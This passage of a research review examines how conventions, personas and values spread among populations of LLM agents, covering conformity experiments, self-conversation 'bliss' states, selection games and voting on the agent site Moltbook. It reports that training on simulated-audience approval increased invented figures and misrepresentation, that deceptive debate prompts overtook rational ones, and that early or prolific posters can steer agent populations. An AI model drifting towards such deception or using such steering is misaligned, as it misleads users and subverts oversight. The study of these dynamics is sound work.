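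These rare departures limit the size of group that can reach full agreement. In a unanimous group of N agents, each departs with a probability of roughly e^(−2k), so about N × e^(−2k) agents will disagree with the majority at any time. This number is below 1 only if k exceeds ln(N)/2, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The pull of the majority also tends to weaken as groups grow. The study's preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, estimates that the largest group that could agree is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

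More capable models generally followed the majority more closely. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in every run, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. These models are now old, but the pattern gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

For the opinion experiments, where majorities sometimes overrode a model's own bias, De Marzo and colleagues worked out the largest bias, h, that a majority can hold out against:

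h = √(1 − 1/k) − artanh(√(1 − 1/k)) / k

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit rises from 0.14 for k = 1.5 to 0.43 for k = 3, so agents that follow the majority more closely can get stuck on opinions they like less. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

To check the formula, the researchers took 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed on that side from those that moved back. For some pairs, adding committed agents equal to less than 10% of the group was enough to make it switch sides. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than everyone else could have the same effect as a larger one.

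Agents copy each other even more strongly when they gain from agreeing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents from a group of 24 and had each agent choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter, whichever it was, and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five games, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. For three of the four models, groups settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds.

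In a version of the game with two letters, Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 70B came to favour M. They chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is consistent with chance. After a match they kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch they switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. A preference appeared only in the third game. Agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 84.8% of the time. Agents that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

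Such asymmetries helped M win more often, although the agents had shown no preference at the start. Asking a fresh agent which persona it prefers could therefore miss a preference that emerges after a few exchanges. Overturning an established choice took a committed group of between 2% and 67% of the agents, depending on the model and the letter.

### Changes along a chain of models

In all these experiments, agents chose between fixed options, but free text also changes as agents pass it on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person, passed the model's version to another instance of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and ran each combination five times. Each text in such a chain is copied exactly once, so the selection part of the Price equation is zero and all the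 change comes from copying.

The models had to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of the results. They then compared the last text in each chain with the first by fitting a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

Differences between the starting texts persist if the line's slope, s, is 1, but every chain ends at the same value if s is 0. Applying the line repeatedly leads to the value I/(1 − s), where I is the intercept. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor, with a strength of 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, the texts move towards 0.5 and the attractor's strength is 0.8.

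Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Open-ended tasks pulled texts towards an attractor more strongly than rephrasing did, presumably because they left more room for the model's own tendencies. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B.

Results from a single step could also be misleading. In one task, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

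The straight line can give only one attractor. With both Llama models, positivity split into two peaks, so the estimated attractor may lie at a value that few texts reached. But the comparison of early and late texts doesn't depend on the line, and it shows that most properties kept changing after the first step, especially in the open-ended tasks.

Forum readers usually see texts by several authors, which can make everyone's writing more alike. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), ten agents wrote new stories by combining those of their neighbours. The stories became similar faster when every agent read all the others' work than when the agents were arranged in a circle and each read only the work of those next to it. The researchers ran each arrangement only five times and call the results preliminary. The finding is consistent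 with what happened on the wiki, where agents that read different pages kept different conventions.

### Conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each reply can build on the whole conversation so far. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model behaved in tests, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" state that such conversations tended to reach. According to the part of the description reprinted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, the copies discussed consciousness, thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual themes, emoji and meditative "silence". In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran the open-ended conversations recalled that basically all of them followed this pattern.

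The state appeared even when models had specific tasks or roles, occurring within 50 turns in about 13% of such automated tests, according to Anthropic as quoted in Nautilus. But copies that could end a conversation usually did so after about seven turns, once they had discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks but before the spiritual part. A short exchange of forum comments might therefore never reach the spiritual part.

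Each reply became part of the text that the next one responded to, so a slight leaning towards gratitude or mysticism could grow from turn to turn even though nobody scored the replies or chose between them. The leaning may still come partly from ratings used in Claude's training, although Anthropic wrote that the state emerged without intentional training for it.

Later measurements suggest that how these conversations end depends on the model version. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. According to a summary, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%) and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%). The bliss ending occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 and disappeared from the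 4.5 generation onwards. In 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations, the messages dwindled to single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's, the copies had circular discussions about why they could not stop.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to show that the bliss ending has not disappeared. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all settled into the bliss state before a dialogue was half over. But its definition of that state also includes "symbolic compression", which could cover the emoji exchanges that Anthropic counted separately. Under either definition, pairs of models still drift into a narrow range of text, and this is not unique to Claude.

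The drift towards gratitude may be part of a broader increase in praise. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measured expressions of admiration early and late in conversations. The average score rose from 0.059 to 0.213 for Gemini Flash Lite and from 0.046 to 0.097 for Claude Haiku. It also rose for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but fell slightly for Grok 4.1 and Nemotron. Agents on a forum could therefore become more complimentary over time for reasons other than votes.

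### How an early or recent lead decides the winner

When agents copy each form in proportion to how often it appears, one form can end up far ahead even though the copying favours none. If all earlier messages stay visible, the first few writers have the most influence. Suppose a page starts with one message in form A and one in form B, and each new writer copies the form of a randomly chosen message. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The third message moves A's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. A's expected final share equals its current share, so this one random choice shifts the expected final share by 17 percentage points. After a thousand messages, the next one shifts it by no more than 0.1 points. With this starting point, A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

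In a feed, old messages scroll out of view, so recent writers have more influence. Suppose that each agent sees the last 30 messages, copies one at random and never writes anything new. Eventually a single form will fill the feed. The next 30 writers will see the newest message, but only one more will see the oldest. A message's chance of being the source of the winning form is proportional to the number of writers who will still see it. If forms A and B each have 15 messages, A wins 74% of the time if its messages are the newest and 26% if they are the oldest. An agent that posts 15 messages during a quiet hour would therefore give its wording a large advantage, whether or not the other agents liked it.

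The wiki combined both situations. Newcomers mostly followed the wording that a page's first writers had set, but new pages tended to take their wording from the feed. De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who writes first, or while others are quiet, can steer such a population without access to the models or their prompts. They also note that human groups usually include people who remember what people did before a convention took hold, whereas these agents knew only what they could see. Coined terms were the easiest to steer because agents had almost no habits that favoured one over another.

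When agents conform, they add to an early lead instead of just preserving it. Group size affects how often luck decides the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated the matching game using choice probabilities taken from four models. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but their responses to past games slightly favoured "African". That word won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and every group of 1,000.

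In small groups, a few chance matches could decide which word won before this slight advantage had any effect. As groups got larger, the chance events averaged out and the model's tendencies determined the winner. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

In these simulations, any two agents could meet. The wiki's patchwork of conventions suggests that chance could have more influence on which conventions spread on a site with thousands of agents, if each one reads only a single page or a short feed.

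## Experiments in which successful agents are copied

Nobody scored the wording on the wiki, so it spread through visibility, habit and luck. In other experiments, agents are scored on a task, and later agents inherit a strategy, a system prompt or a choice of model from those that score well. In some cases, researchers instead train a model on its winning texts, which changes its weights. The score in most of these experiments is a payoff from a game or market, but in a few it is an LLM's judgment of what the agent wrote.

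### Generosity over ten generations

An early example is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), in which groups of 12 agents played a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received twice that amount. The agents could all gain if they all gave, but a single agent did better by keeping its units and accepting the others' gifts. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it. The donor could see only how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

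After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, each about a sentence long, and their scores, which were their final unit counts. Each new agent then wrote a modified strategy of its own, and the game started again. The experiment ran for ten generations.

Cooperation rose across generations when all the agents were built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the most successful run, one agent in the first generation started by giving 40% of its units, and one in the tenth started by giving 62% and had detailed rules for punishing ungenerous agents. With GPT-4o, generosity declined in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose for a while in some runs and then collapsed.

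Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group ends up giving almost nothing if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Such a threshold would resemble those that conformity produces, but five runs are too few to establish that it exists.

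It is also unclear how much of the rise in generosity came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model makes strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them, generosity will rise even if the survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility but do not rule it out. The agents also knew that the richest half would survive, so they could plan for it.

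### A market with a neutral control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids both problems. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote.

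An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The researchers did not tell the agents or Claude how the market paid, and the agents received no feedback and had no memory. Any improvement therefore had to come from which prompts survived and how Claude changed them.

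At first, the average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in five rounds. An agent breaks even in the accuracy market if it gets 80% of its answers right, and in the token market if it uses 100 tokens an answer. The first agents got 37% right and used about 310 tokens an answer.

By the last round, accuracy had risen to 94% and token use to 443 in the accuracy market. In the token market, accuracy had fallen to 10% and token use to 160. The average agent in the token market was still losing money, which fits its higher turnover of about two agents a round, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy market.

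In the token market, selection for brevity lowered accuracy indirectly, because agents that work through a calculation in writing get more answers right but also use more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The reward for a playful tone in ChatGPT had a similar side effect, which was to spread goblin metaphors.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition, with no payments and no bankruptcies. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and their replacements received rewritten copies of prompts chosen at random from the population. Selection has no effect on average under these conditions, so any steady trend must come from the rewriting, which the Price equation counts as change during copying.

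There may well have been such a trend. Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67%, and token use from 310 to 383. Neither change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but there were only ten runs, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias. Claude may tend to add instructions about care and clarity when asked to vary a prompt.

The rise in the accuracy market was 57 points, or 27 points when measured against the neutral runs. Selection probably contributed an amount between these two figures, because the neutral runs involved far more rewriting (48 new prompts per run, compared with about 19 in the accuracy market) and so gave any bias more chances to build up. In the token market, which had almost the same number of rewrites as the neutral runs, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral level, so selection there seems to have overcome a bias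 in the opposite direction.

The researchers attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which was not clearly larger than the rise in the neutral runs.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents in the last round had prompts descended from a single founder's. This never happened in the neutral runs, but the most successful founder's share of the population still grew from 5% to an average of 32%, counting its descendants. A persona can thus spread to about a third of a small population by luck.

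The surviving prompts read like short personas. One from the accuracy market begins "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant", and another tells the agent to "think out loud". Prompts from the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Nobody scored these self-descriptions, so if selection spread them, it was because they affected the agents' behaviour or because they were in the same prompt as an instruction that did.

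The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings in a pilot. They present it as a demonstration that selection can happen, not as an estimate of how strong it is elsewhere. It would be easy to add a neutral version of the donor game in which six randomly chosen agents survive each generation.

### Selfish and collective assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), simulated a much larger population of 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Unlike agents in a market of this kind, these agents interacted directly, and each one's payoff depended on what the others in its group did. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The prompts for the Collective attitude used words such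 as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and those for the Selfish attitude used words such as "self-interested". Each model had written 512 strategies for each attitude and game in advance and turned them into code, so the researchers could run thousands of generations without calling the models again.

The assistants played three games in groups of four or 64. In the public goods game, players can contribute to a fund, which doubles the contributions and shares them equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a reward if at least half the group contributes, and those who don't contribute avoid the cost. In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that recovers if they show restraint and can run out if they don't.

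After each generation, every user looked at one other user chosen at random and adopted that user's model and attitude with the probability

P(copy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, and β, the strength of selection, was 1. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time and any peer at most 73% of the time. If one combination of model and attitude earns 0.1 more than another, its odds against that rival grow by only about 5% a generation. But the simulation ran for 2,000 generations, long enough for even a small advantage to build up. Users copied a peer's model and attitude but not a particular strategy, since people rarely know exactly what their assistant does.

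The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Group size | Collective share | Most common combination | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | GPT, Selfish (65%) | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | GPT, Selfish (38%) | 57% |
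| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | GPT, Selfish (80%) | 23% |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | Gemini, Collective (43%) | 91% |
| Common resource | 64 | 19% | Claude, Selfish (38%) | 15% |

If payoffs had no influence, random copying and the simulation's occasional mutations would leave each attitude with half the users on average. Selection raised the Collective attitude's share above half only in the common resource game with groups of four, and only slightly. In every other case it favoured the Selfish attitude, most strongly in large groups.

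Part of the reason is that a player in a group of four gets back half of each unit it contributes in the public goods game, whereas a player in a group of 64 gets back about 3%. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective assistants by chance. Those groups do very well, and other users then copy their members.

An attitude's name did not always predict the result. When the researchers made selection four times as strong, Selfish assistants built on Gemini came to make up 87% of the population in the common resource game with groups of four. Yet welfare rose to 94%, because Gemini's Selfish strategies managed the stock well in small groups. Payoff selection spreads whatever earns more, and the same label can lead to different behaviour in different models.

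Copying agents that earn higher payoffs does not always favour selfishness. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, simulated 12 agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with strategies written by four models. In each round of this game, a player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each agent had an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and agents with higher payoffs were copied more until all 12 shared one attitude.

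When the attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative attitude took over most often for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. The aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong at random, the aggressive attitude took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Chance alone would give 67%, because two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive. Only three combinations exceeded that, all with strategies by Gemini models.

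Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the disagreement with Willis and colleagues comes from the copying rule or the size of the population. The number of players in each game is a more likely cause. In a pair, an agent can stop cooperating with a player that betrays it, but in an anonymous group of 64 it can only punish everyone. The better results in groups of four also fit this explanation.

### Training on what an audience prefers

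None of these games involved judging an agent's prose. El and Zou (2025) used readers' judgements as the score in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini chose the one it preferred.

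The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience had chosen, along with the reasoning that preceded them. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what audience members thought of each message. Both versions used one round of training and passed on the winning style through the model's weights.

The trained models beat their original versions slightly more than half the time. With training on the winning messages alone, their win rates ranged from 50.1% to 56.3%, where 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked 1,024 new messages per task for dishonesty and other kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after this training.

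| Type of message flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Invented figures in campaign speeches | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Invented figures in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

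Nine of the ten rates rose. The study's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts after text feedback. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The same training reduced Llama's share from 7.8% to 5.5%.

"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what the check measured. It flagged any message containing a number or quantitative claim missing from the source, so a correct figure that the model had learned in training would count. One flagged post did contain an error, giving a death toll of 80 for a bombing in which the article reported at least 78 deaths.

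The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, populist language and misrepresentation both rose again, populist language by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, relative to their starting rates. The rate of invented figures in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. In Qwen's social media posts, training on the winning messages more than doubled the rate of invented figures with the first audience but reduced it by 12% with the second.

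The experiment also had no neutral condition. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on messages picked at random from the same pairs. Fine-tuning a model on its own messages may change its honesty even when the audience's preferences play no part in choosing them. Qwen's sales pitches give some reason to suspect this. Misrepresentation rose by more than half, yet the trained model won only 50.1% of comparisons, so the audience barely preferred the new pitches.

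People did prefer Llama's sales pitches after text feedback to the earlier versions, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases (56%). The significance test treats those choices as independent, although 38 people made them about 49 pairs of pitches, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. El and Zou acknowledge that the simulated audience may have favoured messages in its own style. In an additional test with GPT-4o mini as both writer and audience, text feedback mostly lost its advantage over training on the winners alone. This would make sense if the other models had partly learned GPT-4o mini's writing style from the feedback.

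### Payoff and approval

Selection by payoff and selection by approval affect different parts of a persona. In the accuracy market, an agent could describe itself as anything if its answers were right, so its voice mattered only if it changed those answers. When an LLM reader decides who wins, it scores the voice too, and a false claim can succeed if the reader cannot check it. Selection by payoff is not safer, however. A market that charged for tokens produced agents that were almost always wrong, and when users copied richer neighbours, welfare in the public goods game fell to 4%.

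*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing selection for approval with selection for correctness. Copies of one model debated questions about a story in front of a judge model that had not read it. The debaters followed prompts in seven styles, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of the prompts in each style, and an LLM wrote new ones inspired by the rest. They ran two versions that differed only in the scoring rule. In one, a prompt earned points for winning debates, whichever answer it defended. In the other, pairs of prompts earned points for helping the judge reach the right answer.

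On new questions, the judge was at least as accurate with prompts selected for persuasion as with prompts selected for correctness. In one set of persuasion runs, the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.89. However, that figure includes a style called "inept", for which the researchers deliberately kept the worst prompts, and those prompts alone could produce much of the correlation.

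The order of the styles is less reassuring. In the example that Reedi and colleagues describe, rational prompts led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. We can't tell whether deceptive prompts would have kept their lead, but they could not have taken over the population, because each style kept a fixed number of places. Approval may have damaged accuracy less in these debates than in Moloch's Bargain because an opponent who had read the story could expose a false claim, whereas a seller or poster in that study faced only a rival message.

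El and Zou's result is the most relevant of these to agents that rate one another, because LLM readers chose between texts and their choices changed how a model wrote afterwards. It supports the modest prediction that approval from LLM readers can make charged language and exaggerated claims more common, even when the writer is instructed to be accurate. But the writer didn't rate the readers, and the readers never changed and chose as fictional people rather than as AI agents with views of their own.

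The donor game comes closer to mutual judgement, since each agent decided how much another deserved and the successful ones became the next generation's donors. Populations whose first generations differed in generosity by a few percentage points had opposite outcomes. In an experiment on mutual rating, agents would need to vote on one another's posts and inherit prompts from the agents with the most votes. In a control population, the researchers would shuffle the votes before agents inherited prompts.

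## What agents upvote on Moltbook

In the selection experiments, researchers decided what counted as success. On Moltbook, agents vote on one another's posts with no set task, and the posts, comments and vote totals are public. This makes the site a good place to look for personas that spread because other agents approve of them. But it is also full of spam, abandoned accounts and scripts, which affect almost every figure about it.

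### How the site works

Agents on Moltbook post in topic communities called submolts and can vote posts and comments up or down. Each agent has a reputation score called karma. An upvote adds one point to the author's karma and a downvote removes one, according to Wieczorek's *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the agents work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools and take part in Moltbook on the side.

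At each visit, agents fetch a checklist of instructions called heartbeat.md. The file skill.md describes what agents can do on the site, and rules.md sets limits. The operators can change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once by editing these files. On 5 February, for example, they shortened the interval between visits from a few hours to thirty minutes.

Moltbook is still running but is much quieter than at its launch. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed the site from late January to 6 October 2026 and collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 agents. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few tens of new agents were joining in each day.

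Moltbook itself reported a far larger total of over 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 12% of them ever posted or commented in De Marzo and colleagues' data.

### Few upvotes and almost no downvotes

The most detailed study of voting, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Posts averaged 2.4 upvotes, but 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had none.

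Agents almost never downvoted. Downvotes on posts came to 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10–20% of all votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to label toxic, manipulative and malicious text, and even the ten authors who produced the most of it received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. Votes on Moltbook can therefore promote a persona but hardly ever demote one, and vote counts don't distinguish posts that agents disliked from posts that nobody read.

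A small share of posts and agents received a large share of the upvotes. One per cent of agents received 43.5% of them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of such inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one member has everything. Zerhoudi and colleagues give two Gini coefficients for karma, 0.966 and 0.935, and two for upvotes per agent, 0.901 and 0.931. All four indicate extreme concentration, but the differences within each pair are unexplained.

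Token spam makes the share of posts without upvotes harder to interpret. One submolt, m/general, held 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of those were automated messages that create units of a cryptocurrency. These messages made up about 41% of all posts on the site. If none of them received an upvote, only about 22% of the other posts had no upvotes. The true figure is probably higher, since some spam must have received upvotes, but agents upvoted ordinary posts more often than the overall figure suggests. In De Marzo and colleagues' longer record, 86% of posts with at least one comment also had an upvote.

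Spam also complicates the findings on length. The correlation between a post's word count and its upvotes was only 0.063, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that what agents write does not affect how many votes they get. Yet 84.8% of posts with 500 words or more received a comment or an upvote, compared with 16.6% of posts with one to ten words.

These results are compatible because a correlation with vote totals depends heavily on the few posts with thousands of votes, while the response rate counts only whether a post got any response. Part of the difference in response rates is probably between spam and other posts, since the token messages are only a few words long. The comparison with vote totals covered only length and links, so it cannot rule out an effect of topic, tone or values.

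### What happened when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and identified six changes. They compared activity in the week before each change with the week after, although only four days of data were available after the last change.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
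| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% as posts multiplied |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzles to verify new posts, and looser advice on following | Daily posts rose by 160% |
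| About 1 March | New checklist, including a step to upvote | Daily posts fell by 48% |

The paper's main conclusion is that agents obeyed firm limits and ignored general advice until it appeared as a step in the checklist. For example, the instructions had recommended upvoting before, but only the March checklist told agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy".

The evidence for this example is weak. After the change, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Most posts in the week before the change already had an upvote, so "ignored" is too strong a word for advice about posts. The longer record contains 13.5 million votes on 4.2 million posts, or 3.2 per post, compared with 2.4 in the first 40 days. Agents may have voted more once the checklist included an instruction to vote, but a decline in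 token spam would also raise the average.

The drop in posting is more persuasive evidence. The same checklist told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", and the number of daily posts almost halved. The site did not enforce this advice, so an instruction's place in the checklist may matter more than its strictness.

The wording of the upvote instruction also affects what a vote means. Models tend to be agreeable, so an agent that follows this instruction might rate nearly everything it reads as enjoyable and upvote it. Its votes would then mostly show which posts it saw.

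### Philosophy and identity

The best evidence on which subjects agents upvote comes from a much smaller sample. In late February, Wieczorek searched the site for words such as "science", "study" and "theory", and collected 357 posts and 2,526 replies. Software sorted the texts into 60 topics, which Wieczorek merged by hand into ten groups. Wieczorek then used a regression to compare the posts in each group with the other posts, controlling for tone and number of comments.

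The table shows six of the groups. An upvote ratio of 1 means no difference from other posts. The 95% ranges are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Topic group | Upvote ratio | 95% range | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 1.58 | 1.09–2.30 | More |
| Science and mathematics | 1.39 | 0.88–2.21 | More |
| Human culture | 1.36 | 0.82–2.24 | Fewer |
| Agents' technical design | 1.12 | 0.82–1.53 | More |
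| Identity and consciousness | 0.96 | 0.70–1.30 | More |
| Agents' studies of their own social life | 0.71 | 0.38–1.33 | More |

Philosophy posts were the only group with significantly more upvotes. Posts about identity and consciousness attracted about twice as many comments as other posts but no more upvotes. The exact comment ratio is unclear because the text gives 1.97 but the coefficient implies 2.24. Tone made no significant difference to upvotes or comments.

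The contrast between philosophy and identity is easy to overinterpret. About nine-tenths of the texts in the philosophy group are about the philosophy of mind or whether an AI agent continues to exist between sessions, and many of these could as easily have gone into the identity group. The philosophy group also includes a series of posts promoting an AI with "cultivated" ethics, which its author offered as proof that an AI could "BE ethics". An upvote for philosophy could therefore have gone to a tentative essay about memory or to a boastful advertisement.

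The result for philosophy may also be a fluke. With ten topic groups, at least one would show a difference this large about 15% of the time even if agents had no preferences among topics. Wieczorek did not control for a post's author or its position in the feed, so one popular author who wrote about philosophy could have produced much of the effect.

The identity result compares identity posts with other posts that have the same number of comments. But identity posts had more comments, and posts with more comments had more upvotes, so identity posts may have collected more upvotes in total. The total is what matters for the spread of a persona, because the feed ranks posts by score without adjusting for comments.

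### Who claims to speak for AI agents

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied a narrower kind of self-description, in which an agent makes claims about AI agents as a group. They counted a post as a strong identity claim if its author identified with AI agents and did at least two of the following: said that agents share a situation, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or said what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do.

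The posts were published between 19 April and 3 May. Most were about court rulings, security breaches or new AI products, and 300 ordinary posts served as a comparison. Of the 1,362 posts, 78 made a strong claim. Only 26 of the 227 authors wrote those 78 posts, and two authors wrote 44% of them.

This concentration can make one author's habits look like a general pattern. Strong claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about law and governance, compared with 3.0% of ordinary posts, but one author wrote almost half of the claims about law and governance. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Cha and Kim allowed for repeated posts by the same author, so it is weak evidence that court rulings lead agents in general to assert a shared identity. Cha and Kim compare the most prolific authors to the activists who frame events for human social movements, but accept that a few busy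 accounts with suitable prompts would produce the same data.

Posts that made strong claims drew about as many comments as ordinary posts (95% range: about 14% fewer to 14% more). Posts about outside events drew 27–60% more. Cha and Kim did not test upvotes.

Their labels are uncertain, however. One LLM labeled all the posts, and a second model, Claude Sonnet, checked a sample of 100. Agreement on strong claims was only fair, with a κ of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Claude confirmed 19 of the 50 strong claims in the sample and found no others. If Claude's labels are more accurate, most of the posts in the "strong" group were mislabeled, and the analysis could have missed a real effect on comments. Strong claims would also be even rarer, at perhaps one in a hundred ordinary posts.

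### Content, author standing and feed position

Agents could upvote a post because they like its content (content bias), because they respect its author (prestige bias), or because the feed shows it to them (visibility). Only upvotes due to content bias would show that agents prefer the persona itself.

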